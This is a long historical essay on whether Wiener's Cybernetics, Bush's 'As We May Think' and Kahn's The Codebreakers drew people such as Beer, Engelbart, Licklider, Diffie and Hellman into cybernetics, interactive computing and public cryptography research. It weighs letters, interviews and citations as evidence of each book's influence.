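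*Cybernetics* is only partly a popular text. A biologist could follow the introduction, where Wiener tells the story of the gunners and the tremor in plain words, but would need a good deal of mathematics for the chapter on time series. Wiener called the book "more or less technical" and wrote a second one to meet demand for something lay readers could follow. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) left out the mathematics and wrote much more about society. He warned that people might exploit the new machines selfishly, and protested against organisations in which all orders come from above and no messages go back.

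The historian Steve Heims, who introduced a later reissue of Wiener's second book, says it reached the educated public, but most of Wiener's scientific colleagues did not take his social views seriously. Wiener had publicly refused to do any more military work, which offended or embarrassed many of them. The 1954 revision was tidier and less political, and Heims misses the bluntness of the first edition. Neither edition offered scientists much to work on, so the book probably did more to build Wiener's reputation as a critic of technology than to recruit scientists.

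### Those who came before the book

In his introduction, Wiener also describes how the first cyberneticians met. In the years before the war, Rosenblueth ran a monthly dinner at Harvard Medical School where a speaker read a paper and the others criticized it harshly. A physicist from MIT used to bring colleagues, and Wiener met Rosenblueth at one of these dinners. In 1942 Rosenblueth presented their ideas about feedback at a New York meeting on the nervous system. The Josiah Macy Foundation, a medical charity, sponsored the meeting, and the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, who already knew both men, attended.

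The young logician Walter Pitts and McCulloch published a paper in 1943 that treated nerve cells as logical switches. That summer Pitts's friend Jerome Lettvin, a doctor in Boston, told Wiener about Pitts's work and persuaded Pitts to come and meet him. By the autumn Pitts was at MIT. The following winter Wiener and the mathematician John von Neumann gathered engineers, physiologists and mathematicians at Princeton, where each group found it could already use ideas the others had developed.

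After the war the Macy Foundation paid for a longer series of small conferences, ten between 1946 and 1953, chaired by McCulloch. They brought in psychologists, psychiatrists and anthropologists, including Margaret Mead. Nobody in the original group could have joined because of *Cybernetics*, since Wiener did not coin the word until the summer of 1947. This account is Wiener's own, and he had a stake in it, but he wrote it within a few years of the events, and the dates of the 1943 papers support it.

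In Britain the psychiatrist Ross Ashby published on adaptation and equilibrium in 1940, and Grey Walter, who studied brain waves, was building small robots that steered towards light by the end of the decade. Pickering (2010), in *The Cybernetic Brain*, counts both as first-generation cyberneticians. Ashby owed little to Wiener's circle, and according to Heims, Wiener noticed his work only in the early 1950s. The war had prepared scientists in Britain too, since the government had put most biologists to work on radar and communications, where they learned electronics. In 1949 the neurologist John Bates started the Ratio Club, a London dining club for people who had held ideas like Wiener's before *Cybernetics* appeared.

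The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who later did much to develop interactive computing, also joined through personal contact. He had spent the war at Harvard studying how well listeners understand distorted speech. His colleague Fano (1998) says in the memoir *Joseph Carl Robnett Licklider* that after the war Licklider faithfully attended Wiener's weekly gatherings and learned the new statistical methods there. One of these, autocorrelation, delays a signal, multiplies the delayed copy by the original, and averages the result. A tone of 200 cycles a second repeats every 5 milliseconds, so the average peaks when the delay is 5 milliseconds or a multiple of it. Licklider realised that the nervous system could carry out all three operations, at least approximately, and in 1951 he published a theory of pitch based on this.

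That theory is a record, with a known date, of what Licklider had learned from Wiener, so there is evidence for Fano's account besides his memory. Licklider could have found the mathematics in print, but at the meetings he could ask questions and find out which parts of the method were useful for studying hearing.

### Those the book reached

Stafford Beer is the clearest case of a reader who became a cybernetician. An Englishman, he studied philosophy and psychology for a year at University College London before joining the army. In 1949 he went to work for a steel company in Sheffield, where he set up a group for operational research, the use of mathematics and statistics to plan complicated operations. He read *Cybernetics* in 1950. In 1994 he recalled his reaction as "My God, I'm a cybernetician!" In another version, in Metaphorum's *Stafford Beer*, he wrote to Wiener that he thought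 he was a cybernetician, and Wiener agreed.

Beer was describing recognition more than conversion, as if the book had given him a name for something he was already doing. His publications suggest that his turn to cybernetics took some years. Pickering describes two papers, from 1953 and 1954, on measuring productivity in a steel mill. The second mentions cybernetics only near the end, as an "increasingly discussed subject" that might one day help to control a whole factory. By 1956 Beer was running a department with cybernetics in its name, and in 1959 he published *Cybernetics and Management*. He argued that a company is too complex for anyone to describe fully, so managers should think of it as an organism that must adapt to survive.

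When Beer visited MIT in 1960, he found that Wiener already knew about him and wanted to thank him for spreading his work in Europe. Beer's diary of the trip calls Wiener "my great hero", so the influence is well documented long before the 1994 recollection. It is less certain that Beer needed the book. If engineers were already discussing cybernetics widely by 1954, he would probably have come across the field within a few years anyway. According to Pickering, his main working tools were Ashby's homeostat, a machine that restored its own balance after a disturbance, and Ashby's "law of requisite variety", a principle about how much control is possible.

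Other possible recruits are harder to credit to the book. Gordon Pask, whom Pickering places with Beer in the second British generation, worked with Beer on biological and chemical computers. Beer recalled in 1960 that the British pioneers were "all good friends", so an entrant like Pask could find colleagues without Wiener's help. Michael Arbib, later a leading brain theorist, took his doctorate at MIT. In his memoir, quoted in Man Without Qualities' *From cybernetics to brain theory, and more* (2018), he says that McCulloch contributed more to his graduate education than any other professor at MIT, partly by letting him talk to visiting scientists.

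Herbert Simon was already an established economist and social scientist when he tried to use cybernetics in his own field, and he got little encouragement. *A Coming of (Information) Age Story*, David Auerbach's review of Kline's book in Issues in Science and Technology, mentions a 1954 letter in which Wiener bluntly dismissed economic work by Simon and a colleague. Simon went on to help found artificial intelligence, whose early leaders took a quite different approach to the mind than cybernetics had.

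### Why the readers did not become a discipline

Wiener was unusually clear that his science needed teams of specialists who each had a sound knowledge of the others' fields and worked together for years. Ten physiologists who knew no mathematics, he wrote, would get no further with a mathematical problem than one. He and Rosenblueth had dreamed of an institute for such teams but never got one. Wiener was unlikely to raise the money, since he avoided government and corporate funds that might compromise his independence. A reader in Sheffield or Chicago who came to share Wiener's aim by reading the book had no such team to join.

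Stephan reports Kline's evidence that funders in the 1950s strongly favoured grant proposals that mentioned cybernetics. But the grants mostly went to people who already had posts in physiology, engineering or sociology, and who could drop the word when it went out of fashion. By the 1980s most of the early participants had died or gone back to their original disciplines. Beer, probably the field's best-known manager, never held a full-time academic post. After the army he wanted to do a doctorate in psychology, but University College told him to start again as a first-year undergraduate, so he went into industry.

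The American Society for Cybernetics was not founded until 1964, the year Wiener died. According to Auerbach, the CIA created it because it feared that the United States was falling behind in cybernetics. Wiener himself had refused military money. Auerbach says that the field faded because its leading figures died and younger scientists were less sympathetic. This explanation is true but incomplete, because a field with its own posts and students replaces its leaders when they die.

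The lack of agreed problems probably mattered more than the lack of posts, as a comparison with Claude Shannon shows. Shannon, an engineer and mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published "A Mathematical Theory of Communication" in the same year as *Cybernetics*. He proved that any noisy channel has a maximum rate at which it can carry information reliably, but he did not provide practical codes that came close to that rate. Engineers therefore knew what to look for and could measure how near they were. Wiener gave his readers no comparable target. Finding the feedback in the economy is an appealing goal, but two researchers who take it up may never agree on whether either has succeeded.

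Information theory outlasted cybernetics, and it grew from a technical paper, though Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation also wrote a widely read plain-English introduction to Shannon's theory in 1949. Wiener contributed to the theory directly. Xiong and Proctor (2018), in *Information Processing*, quote Shannon's acknowledgement that Wiener's wartime report on prediction was the first clear treatment of communication as a statistical problem. That report was technical and classified, and almost nobody outside war research could have read it before 1949.

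Meanwhile the word "cybernetics" became less useful. A much-repeated line, attributed to a letter from Shannon, reads, "Use the word 'cybernetics', Norbert, because nobody knows what it means." The line may not be genuine, but other writers did use the word loosely. American Heritage lists *Psycho-Cybernetics* and *The Cybernetic ESP Breakthrough* among the titles of the 1950s and 1960s. By then a student who wanted to take up cybernetics would have had trouble finding out what to study.

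### Information theory in biology

Biology was the obvious place to apply the new ideas, since Wiener had built his case on the nervous system and Schrödinger had already made the gene sound like a message. In 1950 the geneticist Hans Kalmus published "A Cybernetical Aspect of Genetics", which hardly anyone cited. A few years later Henry Quastler, a medical doctor and radiation expert, made a larger attempt with his colleague Sidney Dancoff. Quastler organised a conference at the University of Illinois, and its papers came out in 1953. According to the website Information Philosopher, the contributors made the first estimates of the information in a crystal, a protein and a bacterial cell.

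A simplified calculation of this kind shows what went wrong. A protein is a chain of units of 20 kinds. If all the kinds are equally likely, each unit carries log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, and a chain of 100 units carries about 432. But a random chain of the same length that does nothing also carries 432 bits. Including the way the chain folds, or the position of every atom, raises the total by an amount that depends on how finely the biologist measures. Shannon's theory starts from a fixed list of possible messages, which a telephone engineer has but a biologist studying a cell must make up, so the biologist's answer depends on the list chosen.

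Information theory suits some parts of biology. *Bacteria as computers making computers*, a review of information in genomes, notes that it fits the copying of DNA well, because a cell copies a sequence whatever the sequence means. Yet the review also says that a second symposium, organised by the physicist Hubert Yockey, with papers published in 1958, went well but was soon forgotten.

Shannon had already criticized the fashion for information theory in a short 1956 essay, "The Bandwagon", quoted in Noll's *Claude E. Shannon*. He wrote that the theory had "perhaps been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments", and he doubted that it was necessarily relevant to psychology, economics and other social sciences. John Pierce, another Bell Labs engineer, was harsher. In *The Early Days of Information Theory* (1973), he wrote that most papers on the subject up to 1950 had nothing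 to do with Shannon's work and that many of the first people to discuss the theory had not understood it. So the bandwagon did bring in many people from other fields, but most of them could do nothing useful with the mathematics.

Biologists did keep the vocabulary of cybernetics. In their second paper of 1953, Watson and Crick wrote that the sequence of bases in DNA was probably "the code which carries the genetical information". The zoologist Matthew Cobb says they took these concepts from cybernetics, but his *genetical information 60 years old today* (Why Evolution Is True, 2013) leaves open whether either man had read Wiener or Shannon. They may just have heard the words at Cambridge.

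The historian Lily Kay made a stronger claim. According to *Out of date*, an article on genetics and the British novel, she argued that the language of codes and messages came into biology from cybernetics, computing and military communications, not from genetics itself. A reviewer in American Scientist thought she went too far, since neither Shannon nor Wiener ever worked in molecular biology. The two positions are compatible if, as seems likely, the words spread much further than the methods did.

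### Where the ideas went

In the preface to the 1961 second edition of *Cybernetics*, Wiener recalled that statistical information and control theory had been new and perhaps shocking ideas in 1948. Engineers now knew them so well that he worried the book might seem trite. He still described his theory of brain waves as more a programme than finished work. But by his own account, the general ideas had been accepted, and readers no longer needed a special science to learn them.

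Control theory is the simplest example, though it owed the book less than any other field. Engineers understood feedback before Wiener wrote about it, as he acknowledged. He traced the subject to James Clerk Maxwell's 1868 paper on governors, the devices that regulate the speed of steam engines. After the 1950s, engineers and computer scientists applied better and better feedback theory to complex systems, and largely stopped using the word "cybernetics".

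Psychology changed more. In the first half of the century most American psychologists were behaviourists, who studied responses to stimuli and avoided theories about what happened in between. Xiong and Proctor argue that cybernetics and information theory gave psychologists a respectable way to discuss what happened in between, as a flow of information through stages with feedback between them. Licklider's theory of pitch was an early example. Heims also traces cognitive science to the post-war discussions of cybernetics and the wartime work of the British psychologist Kenneth Craik, but he thinks the field left out feeling, culture and history, which Wiener cared about.

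The name "cybernetics" survived in brain research. Arbib (2025), in *Artificial intelligence meets brain theory (again)*, describes the founding in 1961 of the journal *Kybernetik*, whose stated aim covered information and control in "both organisms and automata", echoing Wiener's subtitle. The journal was renamed *Biological Cybernetics* in 1975. Its editors, Lindner, Thomas and Fellous (2020), widened its scope beyond the brain in *A Renewed Vision for Biological Cybernetics* because control theory and information theory were proving more and more fruitful in the rest of biology, which suggests that Quastler may have been too early.

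Auerbach makes the largest claim, that the success of neural networks, which learn from data, shows the cyberneticians were right about AI. Wiener and his friends thought of a mind as part of a creature that acts on its surroundings and learns from the results. The researchers who dominated AI in the 1960s and 1970s, Simon among them, instead tried to reproduce thought by manipulating symbols according to logical rules.

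He is right that learning has beaten hand-written rules, but the language models behind today's strongest AI systems learned mostly from text, without bodies or surroundings to act on, and Arbib stresses how little they resemble brains. Their closest link with the cyberneticians is the artificial neuron, which McCulloch and Pitts introduced in a technical paper in 1943. Lettvin brought that work to Wiener's attention five years before *Cybernetics* came out.

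## Bush's "As We May Think" and interactive computing

J. C. R. Licklider, the psychologist who went to Wiener's weekly gatherings after the war, later helped bring about interactive computing, in which a person works at a screen and the machine responds at once. Well into the 1960s, most users handed over a program on punched cards and came back later for the result. Histories of interactive computing often begin with Vannevar Bush's essay *As We May Think*, published in *The Atlantic* in 1945, three years before *Cybernetics*. Its best-known reader is Douglas Engelbart, who invented the mouse. His story is easier to check than most because in 1962, when he was still little known, he wrote down what he thought he owed to Bush.

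### The desk that nobody built

At MIT, Bush had built the Differential Analyzer, a giant mechanical computer for solving equations. During the war he directed the US Office of Scientific Research and Development, which coordinated the work of some 6,000 scientists. In July 1945 he proposed that, once the fighting stopped, they should make the world's store of knowledge easier to use. Scientists were publishing far more than anyone could consult, and Bush blamed much of the trouble on indexes, in which a reader has to go down through classes and subclasses to find one item and then return to the top to look for the next. He thought the mind works by association instead.

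Bush imagined a desk, the memex, in which a person "stores all his books, records, and communications". According to American Libraries' *The Past Is Prologue*, it would hold a library on microfilm, with several screens for reading, a scanner for adding pages and a printer. The owner could view two documents side by side and link them by pressing a key, and either one would then bring up the other. A series of links made a trail. Bush's example was a reader who wants to know why the short Turkish bow did better than the English longbow in the Crusades. The reader links an encyclopedia article to a passage in a history book, adds a side trail on elasticity and a page of notes, and years later copies the whole trail for a friend.

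An example with invented numbers shows the appeal of trails. Suppose a library holds a million items and each step of its index narrows the choice to a tenth. Finding one item takes six steps, since 10⁶ = 1,000,000, so finding 20 related items takes 6 × 20 = 120. If somebody has already linked the 20 in a trail, the reader takes six steps to the first and 19 more along the trail, 25 in all. Unlike an index, the trail also gives the reader the judgement of whoever decided that those 20 items belonged together.

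Bush never built the memex. *The Technical Evolution of Vannevar Bush's Memex* (Barnet, 2008) traces the design to his work of the 1930s, when many people expected microfilm to put all knowledge within everyone's reach. One of his machines from that period, a codebreaking device for the Navy, was so unreliable that it did not start when it was unpacked in Washington. Another, the Rapid Selector, searched business records and was partly funded by Eastman Kodak and the National Cash Register company. According to the short history *Memory expanded*, Bush seems not to have known that an inventor named Goldberg already held a 1931 patent in the same area. A specialist in document retrieval would therefore have found little new machinery in the essay. The memex also had no digital computer. It could store and display pages but could not process their contents, so anyone who wanted an interactive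 machine had to add that ability.

Other people had written about such machines, but none had Bush's position. The Associated Press ran an 800-word story about the essay the day it was published, and *Time* covered it too. In early September, *Life* printed a condensed version with specially drawn illustrations and a subtitle about a world in which machines "Will Start To Think". The subtitle was misleading about the memex, but *Life* reached many people who never saw *The Atlantic*.

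### What Engelbart told Bush

One of them was Doug Engelbart, a twenty-year-old radar technician in the US Navy. He had reached the Philippines just after Japan surrendered and was waiting on Leyte for his next posting. He wandered into a Red Cross library in a hut on stilts and came across the essay. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute's *The MIT/Brown Vannevar Bush Symposium*, he read the version in *Life* in September 1945.

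Engelbart wrote to Bush on 24 May 1962, asking permission to quote the essay at length in a report for the Air Force. *Letter to Vannevar Bush and Program On Human Effectiveness* (Engelbart, 1962) reproduces the letter with a summary of his research plans. Engelbart, then an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California, remembered reading the essay avidly on Leyte and said it had "probably influenced me quite basically". Afterwards he finished his degree in electrical engineering and worked at a government aeronautics laboratory until 1951, when he got fed up with his "goalless role" and formulated the goal he was still pursuing. About three years before the letter, he found the essay again and was "rather startled" at how closely his own direction matched Bush's.

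Engelbart's letter to Bush is much better evidence than a memoir from the 1990s. In 1962 interactive computing had few practitioners and no official history, so Engelbart had no founding story to protect. But he was writing nearly seventeen years after reading the essay and eleven after choosing his goal, and he was asking a famous man for a favour. People in that position usually exaggerate what they owe. Engelbart wrote "probably", which suggests that he was unsure of the essay's influence.

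Engelbart's surprise on finding the essay again suggests that he had not set out in 1951 to build a memex with a computer inside, since he would then have remembered whose idea it was. The surprise fits equally well whether he had absorbed Bush's idea and forgotten the source or had arrived at something similar independently. Nothing in the letter shows which happened, and Engelbart did not claim that it did.

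Douglas Engelbart's daughter and business partner, Christina Engelbart, leaves Bush out of her account of 1951 in *A Lifetime Pursuit*. After getting engaged, Engelbart began to think about what his career was for and asked what an engineer could do about the world's problems. He had read about computers, and as a radar technician he had seen information on a screen. He began to picture people sitting at displays and "flying around" in a space of information. His radar work and his reading about computers could account for all of this, although Bush may well have made him readier to combine them.

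The evidence that Bush's essay prompted Engelbart's change of direction, six years after he read it, is weak. The Doug Engelbart Institute, which would have every reason to welcome evidence of an early influence, says that the essay did not appear in his work until about 1959 or 1960. He then found a copy, filled its margins with notes and discussed it at length in his 1962 report, so it clearly mattered to him once he was planning his research programme. A notebook or graduate-school application from 1951 that mentioned Bush would greatly strengthen the case for an earlier influence.

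### How the story became firmer

Later writers have mostly dropped the "probably". The Computer History Museum says that some years after the war Engelbart had an epiphany that perhaps a digital computer could form the heart of a system like the one he had read about. That would make his goal in 1951 an improved memex, which is hard to reconcile with his surprise in 1959. The guide to his papers at the Online Archive of California calls him "an early believer in Bush's idea", and also moves his time in the Philippines to the late 1940s. A 1997 journal article, *Douglas Carl Engelbart Developing the Underlying Concepts for Contemporary Computing*, dates the start of his vision to just after the war and then turns directly to his reading of Bush. Hidden Heroes' *A Machine for Thinking* places the epiphany itself in the Philippines and says he realised two decades later that he could start building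 something. But by 1965, two decades after Leyte, he had already had Air Force support for four years.

Engelbart himself gave the article little or no credit for his change of career. In a discussion published in 1988, he said that it had "thrilled the hell out of me". This is livelier than anything in the letter, but it describes his excitement and doesn't mention a change of career. In 2000, an interviewer asked him how the article had inspired him. His reply, in Invisible Revolution's *The Atlantic Monthly Article*, was that his main ideas about portraying language more flexibly dated from about 1960 or 1961, and "it had been 15 years since I had read that article".

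The sharpest correction comes from a user named cengelbart, apparently Christina Engelbart, who commented on the Hidden Heroes account through Hypothesis (2022), a service for annotating web pages. She called the idea that Bush's article led to Engelbart's driving vision a "common myth" and pointed readers to his own description of his epiphany. His family has an interest in this claim, since his vision looks more original if it owed little to Bush, but the dates in the 1962 letter support her.

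The letter supports a version in which the sailor read the magazine, spent six years on other things, and later could not say how much it had affected him. The simpler version, in which he read it in a jungle hut and went on to build what it described, makes a very good story, and writers with little space will naturally prefer it.

### Cited more than understood

The same thing happened on a larger scale in the research literature. The information scientist Linda Smith studied what later papers cited Bush's essay for, and her first study, in 1980, found many that cited it as a turning point. According to *Memex as Icon* (2016), a blog post by a digital-humanities reader tired of seeing the memex everywhere, most of those citations were "perfunctory" and may have come from authors who hardly knew the essay.

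Smith returned to the question in 1991. *From Memex to Hypertext* (Landow, 1992), a review of the book that contains her second study, lists the five headings under which she sorted mentions of Bush's essay: historical perspective, hardware, information store, association and selection, and personal information system. She found that few of the writers who mentioned the essay showed much understanding of what Bush had proposed. According to Barnet, she also found that they all agreed that modern hypertext (text with links that a reader can follow) goes back to the essay. In every decade someone announced that technology had finally caught up with Bush's ideas.

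Citation counts overstate the influence of Bush's essay, whereas they understate Wikipedia's. In *The Seven Ages of Information Retrieval*, a talk at the symposium for the essay's fiftieth anniversary, Michael Lesk reported that the essay received 96 citations in the Science Citation Index from 1988 to 1995, a remarkable number for a magazine article from 1945. But if Smith's pattern held in those years, many of the 96 show only that their authors knew they were expected to mention Bush.

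In *As We Will Think* (1972), Ted Nelson, who coined the word "hypertext", found it strange that specialists in information retrieval had taken Bush's essay to heart, because most of them were building systems to index documents and Bush thought poorly of indexing. Landow was reminded of Oscar Wilde's remark that Wordsworth found in stones the sermons he had already hidden there. Nelson also disagreed with Bush. A reader on a memex trail follows the sequence somebody has laid down and has a choice only where two trails cross, but Nelson wanted readers to move freely among linked pieces.

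Some researchers did get a usable idea from Bush, though very late. By the end of the 1980s, most people working on hypertext thought in terms of links, as Nelson did. At a 1989 conference, Zellweger gave a talk on paths through sets of documents. It led several hypertext researchers to return to Bush's trails and propose systems built primarily around them. They were already in the field, so the essay gave them an idea to work on but did not recruit them.

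### Licklider had not read it

In 1965 Licklider published *Libraries of the Future*, a study of how people might use computers to consult the whole body of recorded knowledge. Tavosanis (2017), in *Libraries, Linguistics and Artificial Intelligence*, notes that Bush's essay is the only forerunner Licklider names for the book's overall vision. Licklider explains in the preface that he had read the essay only at the end of his work, so the citation doesn't mean that reading Bush prompted the book. He had known the essay's outline for some time, and its influence had come to him "indirectly, through the community" of people working on the subject.

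Licklider had also come to the problem on his own. In the 1950s, while still a hearing researcher, he tracked how he spent his working days and found that much of his time went to mechanical tasks that required no intelligence. He concluded that machines could do most of that work better. This led him to write "Man-Computer Symbiosis", which he published in 1960, years before he read Bush.

At least one founder of interactive computing, Licklider, arrived at his ideas without reading "As We May Think," which makes it more believable that Engelbart could have done so too. The comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because Licklider had heard the gist from others. Bush had named his idea the memex and described it as a desk, so a colleague could explain it in two sentences. Few technical papers spread so easily by word of mouth. This kind of influence leaves almost no record, and Licklider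 is unusual in having admitted to it.

Bush may also have influenced Licklider through the people who paid for the book. In 1961 the Council on Library Resources, which the Ford Foundation had set up in 1956, began an inquiry into the library of the future, for which it chose Licklider, then at the consulting firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman. Smith (2015), in *Procognitive Systems*, discusses the role of the council's president, Verner Clapp, in funding the study. In his foreword Clapp described a "proliferation of publication" that had seemed to choke research libraries since the war. Bush had made the same complaint to a national audience sixteen years before the inquiry, and his essay probably helped to make a request for a machine-based answer seem reasonable. It is impossible to tell from Clapp's wording how much the essay helped, since librarians could see for themselves that their shelves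 were full.

### Money and a plan of work

After 1951 Engelbart had a goal but almost no means of pursuing it. He went to the University of California, Berkeley, where the university's own computer was still unfinished when he left and the nearest working one was probably on the other side of the country. He earned his doctorate in 1955, along with half a dozen patents on electronic components. A colleague warned him that if he kept talking about his "wild ideas" he would remain an acting assistant professor for ever. He moved to SRI in 1957 and earned another dozen patents before the institute let him pursue his own research in 1959. He told Bush in the 1962 letter that for most of that time he had met "almost nothing but negative reactions". Although millions of people could have seen "As We May Think" in a magazine, it had not brought him a single colleague who shared his aim.

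His luck changed in March 1961, when the Air Force Office of Scientific Research began to pay for half his time. The result was the report he mentioned to Bush, *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). In the summary he sent with the letter, Engelbart wrote that people solve problems by manipulating symbols, and that how well they do it depends on four things a designer can change: the language they think in, their tools, their working methods and their training. He proposed to change these together. A test subject would have a computer on call at all times, with a display and controls built for the purpose. Researchers would give the subject a set of programs and methods, measure performance on chosen tasks, and keep the combinations that helped. The tasks would start with composing and revising text and diagrams and work up through programming and calculating to planning. The first outsiders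 to benefit would probably be computer programmers.

A psychologist or an engineer who read Engelbart's plan could see what to do in the first month. It called for a team of eight to ten people and named the disciplines they should come from. "As We May Think" had described a goal but not how to reach it, so Engelbart cited it for the benefits of joining people and machines closely. He listed it first among the works that had pointed out those benefits, and told Bush that for examples it was "quite the best that I have found in print." For guidance on the early work he turned to technical papers on artificial intelligence by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky.

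Licklider's 1960 paper was more technical than Bush's essay and less of a work plan than Engelbart's report. He argued that people should work with computers directly, and proposed three kinds of equipment: a desktop screen on which the user could write and draw, a large wall display for meetings, and machines that could speak and recognise speech. These resembled existing prototypes, and the screen drew on early computer work at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory.

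In October 1962 Licklider took charge of a new office at the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which funded long-range research for the Pentagon, and could now pay for the work he had been recommending. Engelbart's report matched his own ideas, and he began to direct money to SRI. Some of his colleagues objected that Palo Alto was too remote and lacked the programming talent to justify the expense. According to Christina Engelbart, another government agency had already turned Engelbart down in almost the same words, although it rated the proposal "very interesting". The decision to fund Engelbart seems to have depended on Licklider, who happened to share his purpose but had not yet read Bush.

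Engelbart had his own laboratory from 1963, but its first two years on ARPA money were relatively unproductive. Robert Taylor, a psychologist at NASA, then paid for a comparison of pointing devices for computer screens. Engelbart sketched one he had thought of years before, the engineer Bill English built it, and it did best in the tests. Nobody can remember who first called it the mouse. When Licklider left ARPA in 1964, he recommended as his successor Ivan Sutherland, who had written the drawing program Sketchpad, and Taylor later took over from Sutherland. All three kept funding computers that several people could use at once and that could show graphics, so researchers could count on continued funding. By 1967 ARPA was sponsoring thirteen computer research laboratories.

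The following year, at a conference in San Francisco, Engelbart demonstrated his group's system to more than a thousand people. He worked it from the stage while colleagues joined in by video from the laboratory. It was the first time the mouse, linked documents and on-screen conferencing had been shown working together in public, and the audience gave a standing ovation. Barnet argues that people learn from a working prototype in a way they cannot from a proposal on paper, and her best example is Bush's own Differential Analyzer. A mechanic who helped to build and run it learned what differential equations were without formal lessons, and several engineers who worked on it, including Claude Shannon, went on to found or transform other fields. Nobody could learn from the memex in this way because it existed only on paper.

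Engelbart's laboratory had 47 people at its peak. People who joined it got salaries, a computer and a list of things to build. When SRI sold the system to a commercial firm in 1977 and the laboratory moved there the next year, some of its researchers went to Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto instead. Unlike Engelbart in 1951, they could change employers and stay in the same field.

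## Kahn's The Codebreakers and public research on cryptography

Around 1970, many people worked on cryptography, the making and breaking of codes and ciphers, but nearly all of them worked for governments and kept their results secret. The fullest account on sale was a popular history, David Kahn's *The Codebreakers* (1967). Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who did more than anyone to start public research in the field, had both come across the book before they met.

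### A history in place of a literature

According to Whitfield Diffie's *Foreword* (1996) to the handbook *Applied Cryptography*, cryptographers published much as other specialists did until the First World War. After that the US Army and Navy made the important advances in secret, and by 1945 the public literature had died. The one great exception was a 1949 paper by Claude Shannon that applied information theory to secrecy. It came out of his war work, and Diffie thinks the government may have declassified it by mistake. A few mathematicians, such as Jack Levine, published on ciphers in the following years but did not pursue Shannon's approach. Diffie calls the period from 1949 to 1967 "barren".

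Kahn was a newspaper reporter who had loved codes since reading a popular book about them, Fletcher Pratt's *Secret and Urgent*, when he was young. In 1960 two analysts from the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, defected to the Soviet Union. The scandal prompted Kahn to write a magazine article, which won him a book contract. In March 1966 his publisher, Macmillan, gave the manuscript to the government without asking him. NSA officials considered planting a hostile review, and an intelligence committee recommended "low-key actions", short of going to court, to discourage Kahn and any publisher. Kahn agreed to some cuts, mainly about the NSA's dealings with its British counterpart, GCHQ. The cuts were not central to the book and removed very little about how ciphers worked.

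The published book had some 1,200 pages and began with ancient Egypt. Diffie says that it contained no new technical ideas but sold well, and made tens of thousands of people who "had never given the matter a ..." aware of cryptography. He adds that a trickle of new papers followed, but does not say that the book caused them. Another likely cause was Horst Feistel's work at IBM. Feistel, who had worked on military identification systems, began developing ciphers there at about the same time, and by the early 1970s IBM had released several technical reports on them.

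### Diffie already had his problems

In a 1992 interview (Furger, *Interview with Whitfield Diffie*, 2002), Diffie gave a detailed account of how he came to cryptography. Ciphers had fascinated him at the age of ten, when a teacher spent a day on them and his father borrowed a library's books on the subject. His interest lapsed until 1965, when somebody told him that the NSA encrypted the telephone calls inside its own building. This was untrue, but Diffie believed it and wondered what good the encryption would do. Two callers would need to share a secret key, which a central office usually issued. They would then have to trust that office, and Diffie valued cryptography because it meant not having to trust other people. He began to ask how two strangers anywhere in North America could make a secure call.

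Diffie's second problem came from John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, whom he went to work for at Stanford. Around 1970 McCarthy wrote a paper about people buying and selling through home computer terminals. Diffie could not see what would replace the signature on a contract. A written signature is useful because it is hard to copy, but anyone can copy a digital document exactly.

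In 1972 Larry Roberts, who by then ran the ARPA office that Licklider had started, wanted to protect the agency's computer network. The NSA turned him down, so he asked McCarthy, who put together a cipher with two colleagues. Diffie started studying how much computing the cipher needed and, as he did, "gradually became willing" to read the older literature. He began *The Codebreakers* late that autumn and read it very slowly. By the spring of 1973 he was working only on cryptography. McCarthy was fed up with him, and Diffie went on leave.

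Diffie had been thinking about secure calls for seven years, and about signatures for two or three, when he started reading Kahn's book. The book may still have deepened his commitment, since cryptography went from a side interest to his full-time work in the months when he was reading it. But he also had McCarthy's cipher in those months, and his account does not separate the effects of the two. Two other versions of the story do not mention Kahn. Tom Rocks Maths' *Discovery of Public Key Cryptography with Whitfield Diffie* (2021), a short summary of an interview, says the network problem hooked him at once. In Communications of the ACM's *Q&A*, he and Hellman discuss the 1965 remark, McCarthy's paper and their contacts at IBM.

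### Hellman's three influences

Hellman gives the book more credit. In Plutte's *Martin Hellman* (2011), an interview for the Computer History Museum, he names three things that led him to cryptography. One was Kahn's book, and he also heard Kahn speak at a symposium on information theory in 1969. Another was the year he spent at IBM from 1968, when he had lunch with Feistel and saw that the company was spending a good deal of money on ciphers. The third was Shannon's 1949 paper, which Peter Elias, an early information theorist, gave him at MIT, where Hellman taught from 1969 to 1971. From it he realised that cryptography was a branch of the subject he had trained in.

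The book can account for the earliest step into a new field, learning that the problem exists. IBM persuaded Hellman that the problem mattered commercially, and Shannon showed him that he already had the tools for it. But Hellman worked in Feistel's department and would have heard about ciphers anyway. Kahn may have made him more eager to listen when they came up at lunch, which is a smaller contribution than recruiting him.

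Simon Singh's *The Codebreakers*, a notice on the science writer's website, describes Kahn's book as partly responsible for inspiring a new generation of university researchers and gives Hellman as its example. A summary of Hellman's 2020 oral history, Stanford University's *Martin E. Hellman*, mentions IBM, Feistel and Shannon but not Kahn, though it may omit a book that Hellman talked about.

Colleagues told Hellman in the early 1970s that he was foolish to work on cryptography, because the NSA had a vast budget and probably already knew whatever he might discover. If he did find something good, they said, the government would classify it. He had answers ready, but he later called them rationalisations in *Work on Cryptography*, writing that he was going to do the work anyway and was drawn to the subject "in a way that defies rational explanation". He risked less than Diffie did at first,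 since he kept his university post and paid his way with ordinary research in information theory.

One document from the time connects both men with the book. *New Directions in Cryptography* (Diffie and Hellman, 1976) cites three pages of *The Codebreakers* on the history of the one-time pad, a cipher with a random key as long as the message, and cites Shannon for the theory behind it. The Wikipedia figures suggest that researchers seldom cite popular works, but in this case Diffie and Hellman had hardly anything more respectable to cite. The citation shows that they were using Kahn as a source by 1976, but not that he had brought them to the subject.

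### What the book could not supply

Kahn's history did not cover what the IBM group or the NSA currently knew, so once Diffie had decided to work on cryptography, he spent much of 1973 and 1974 travelling around the country to ask people. IBM's laboratory in Yorktown Heights then had the only significant cryptographic group outside the government. Alan Konheim, a mathematician there, was under a secrecy order and would tell Diffie almost nothing, but he suggested that Diffie look up Hellman at Stanford, because two people could work on a problem better than one.

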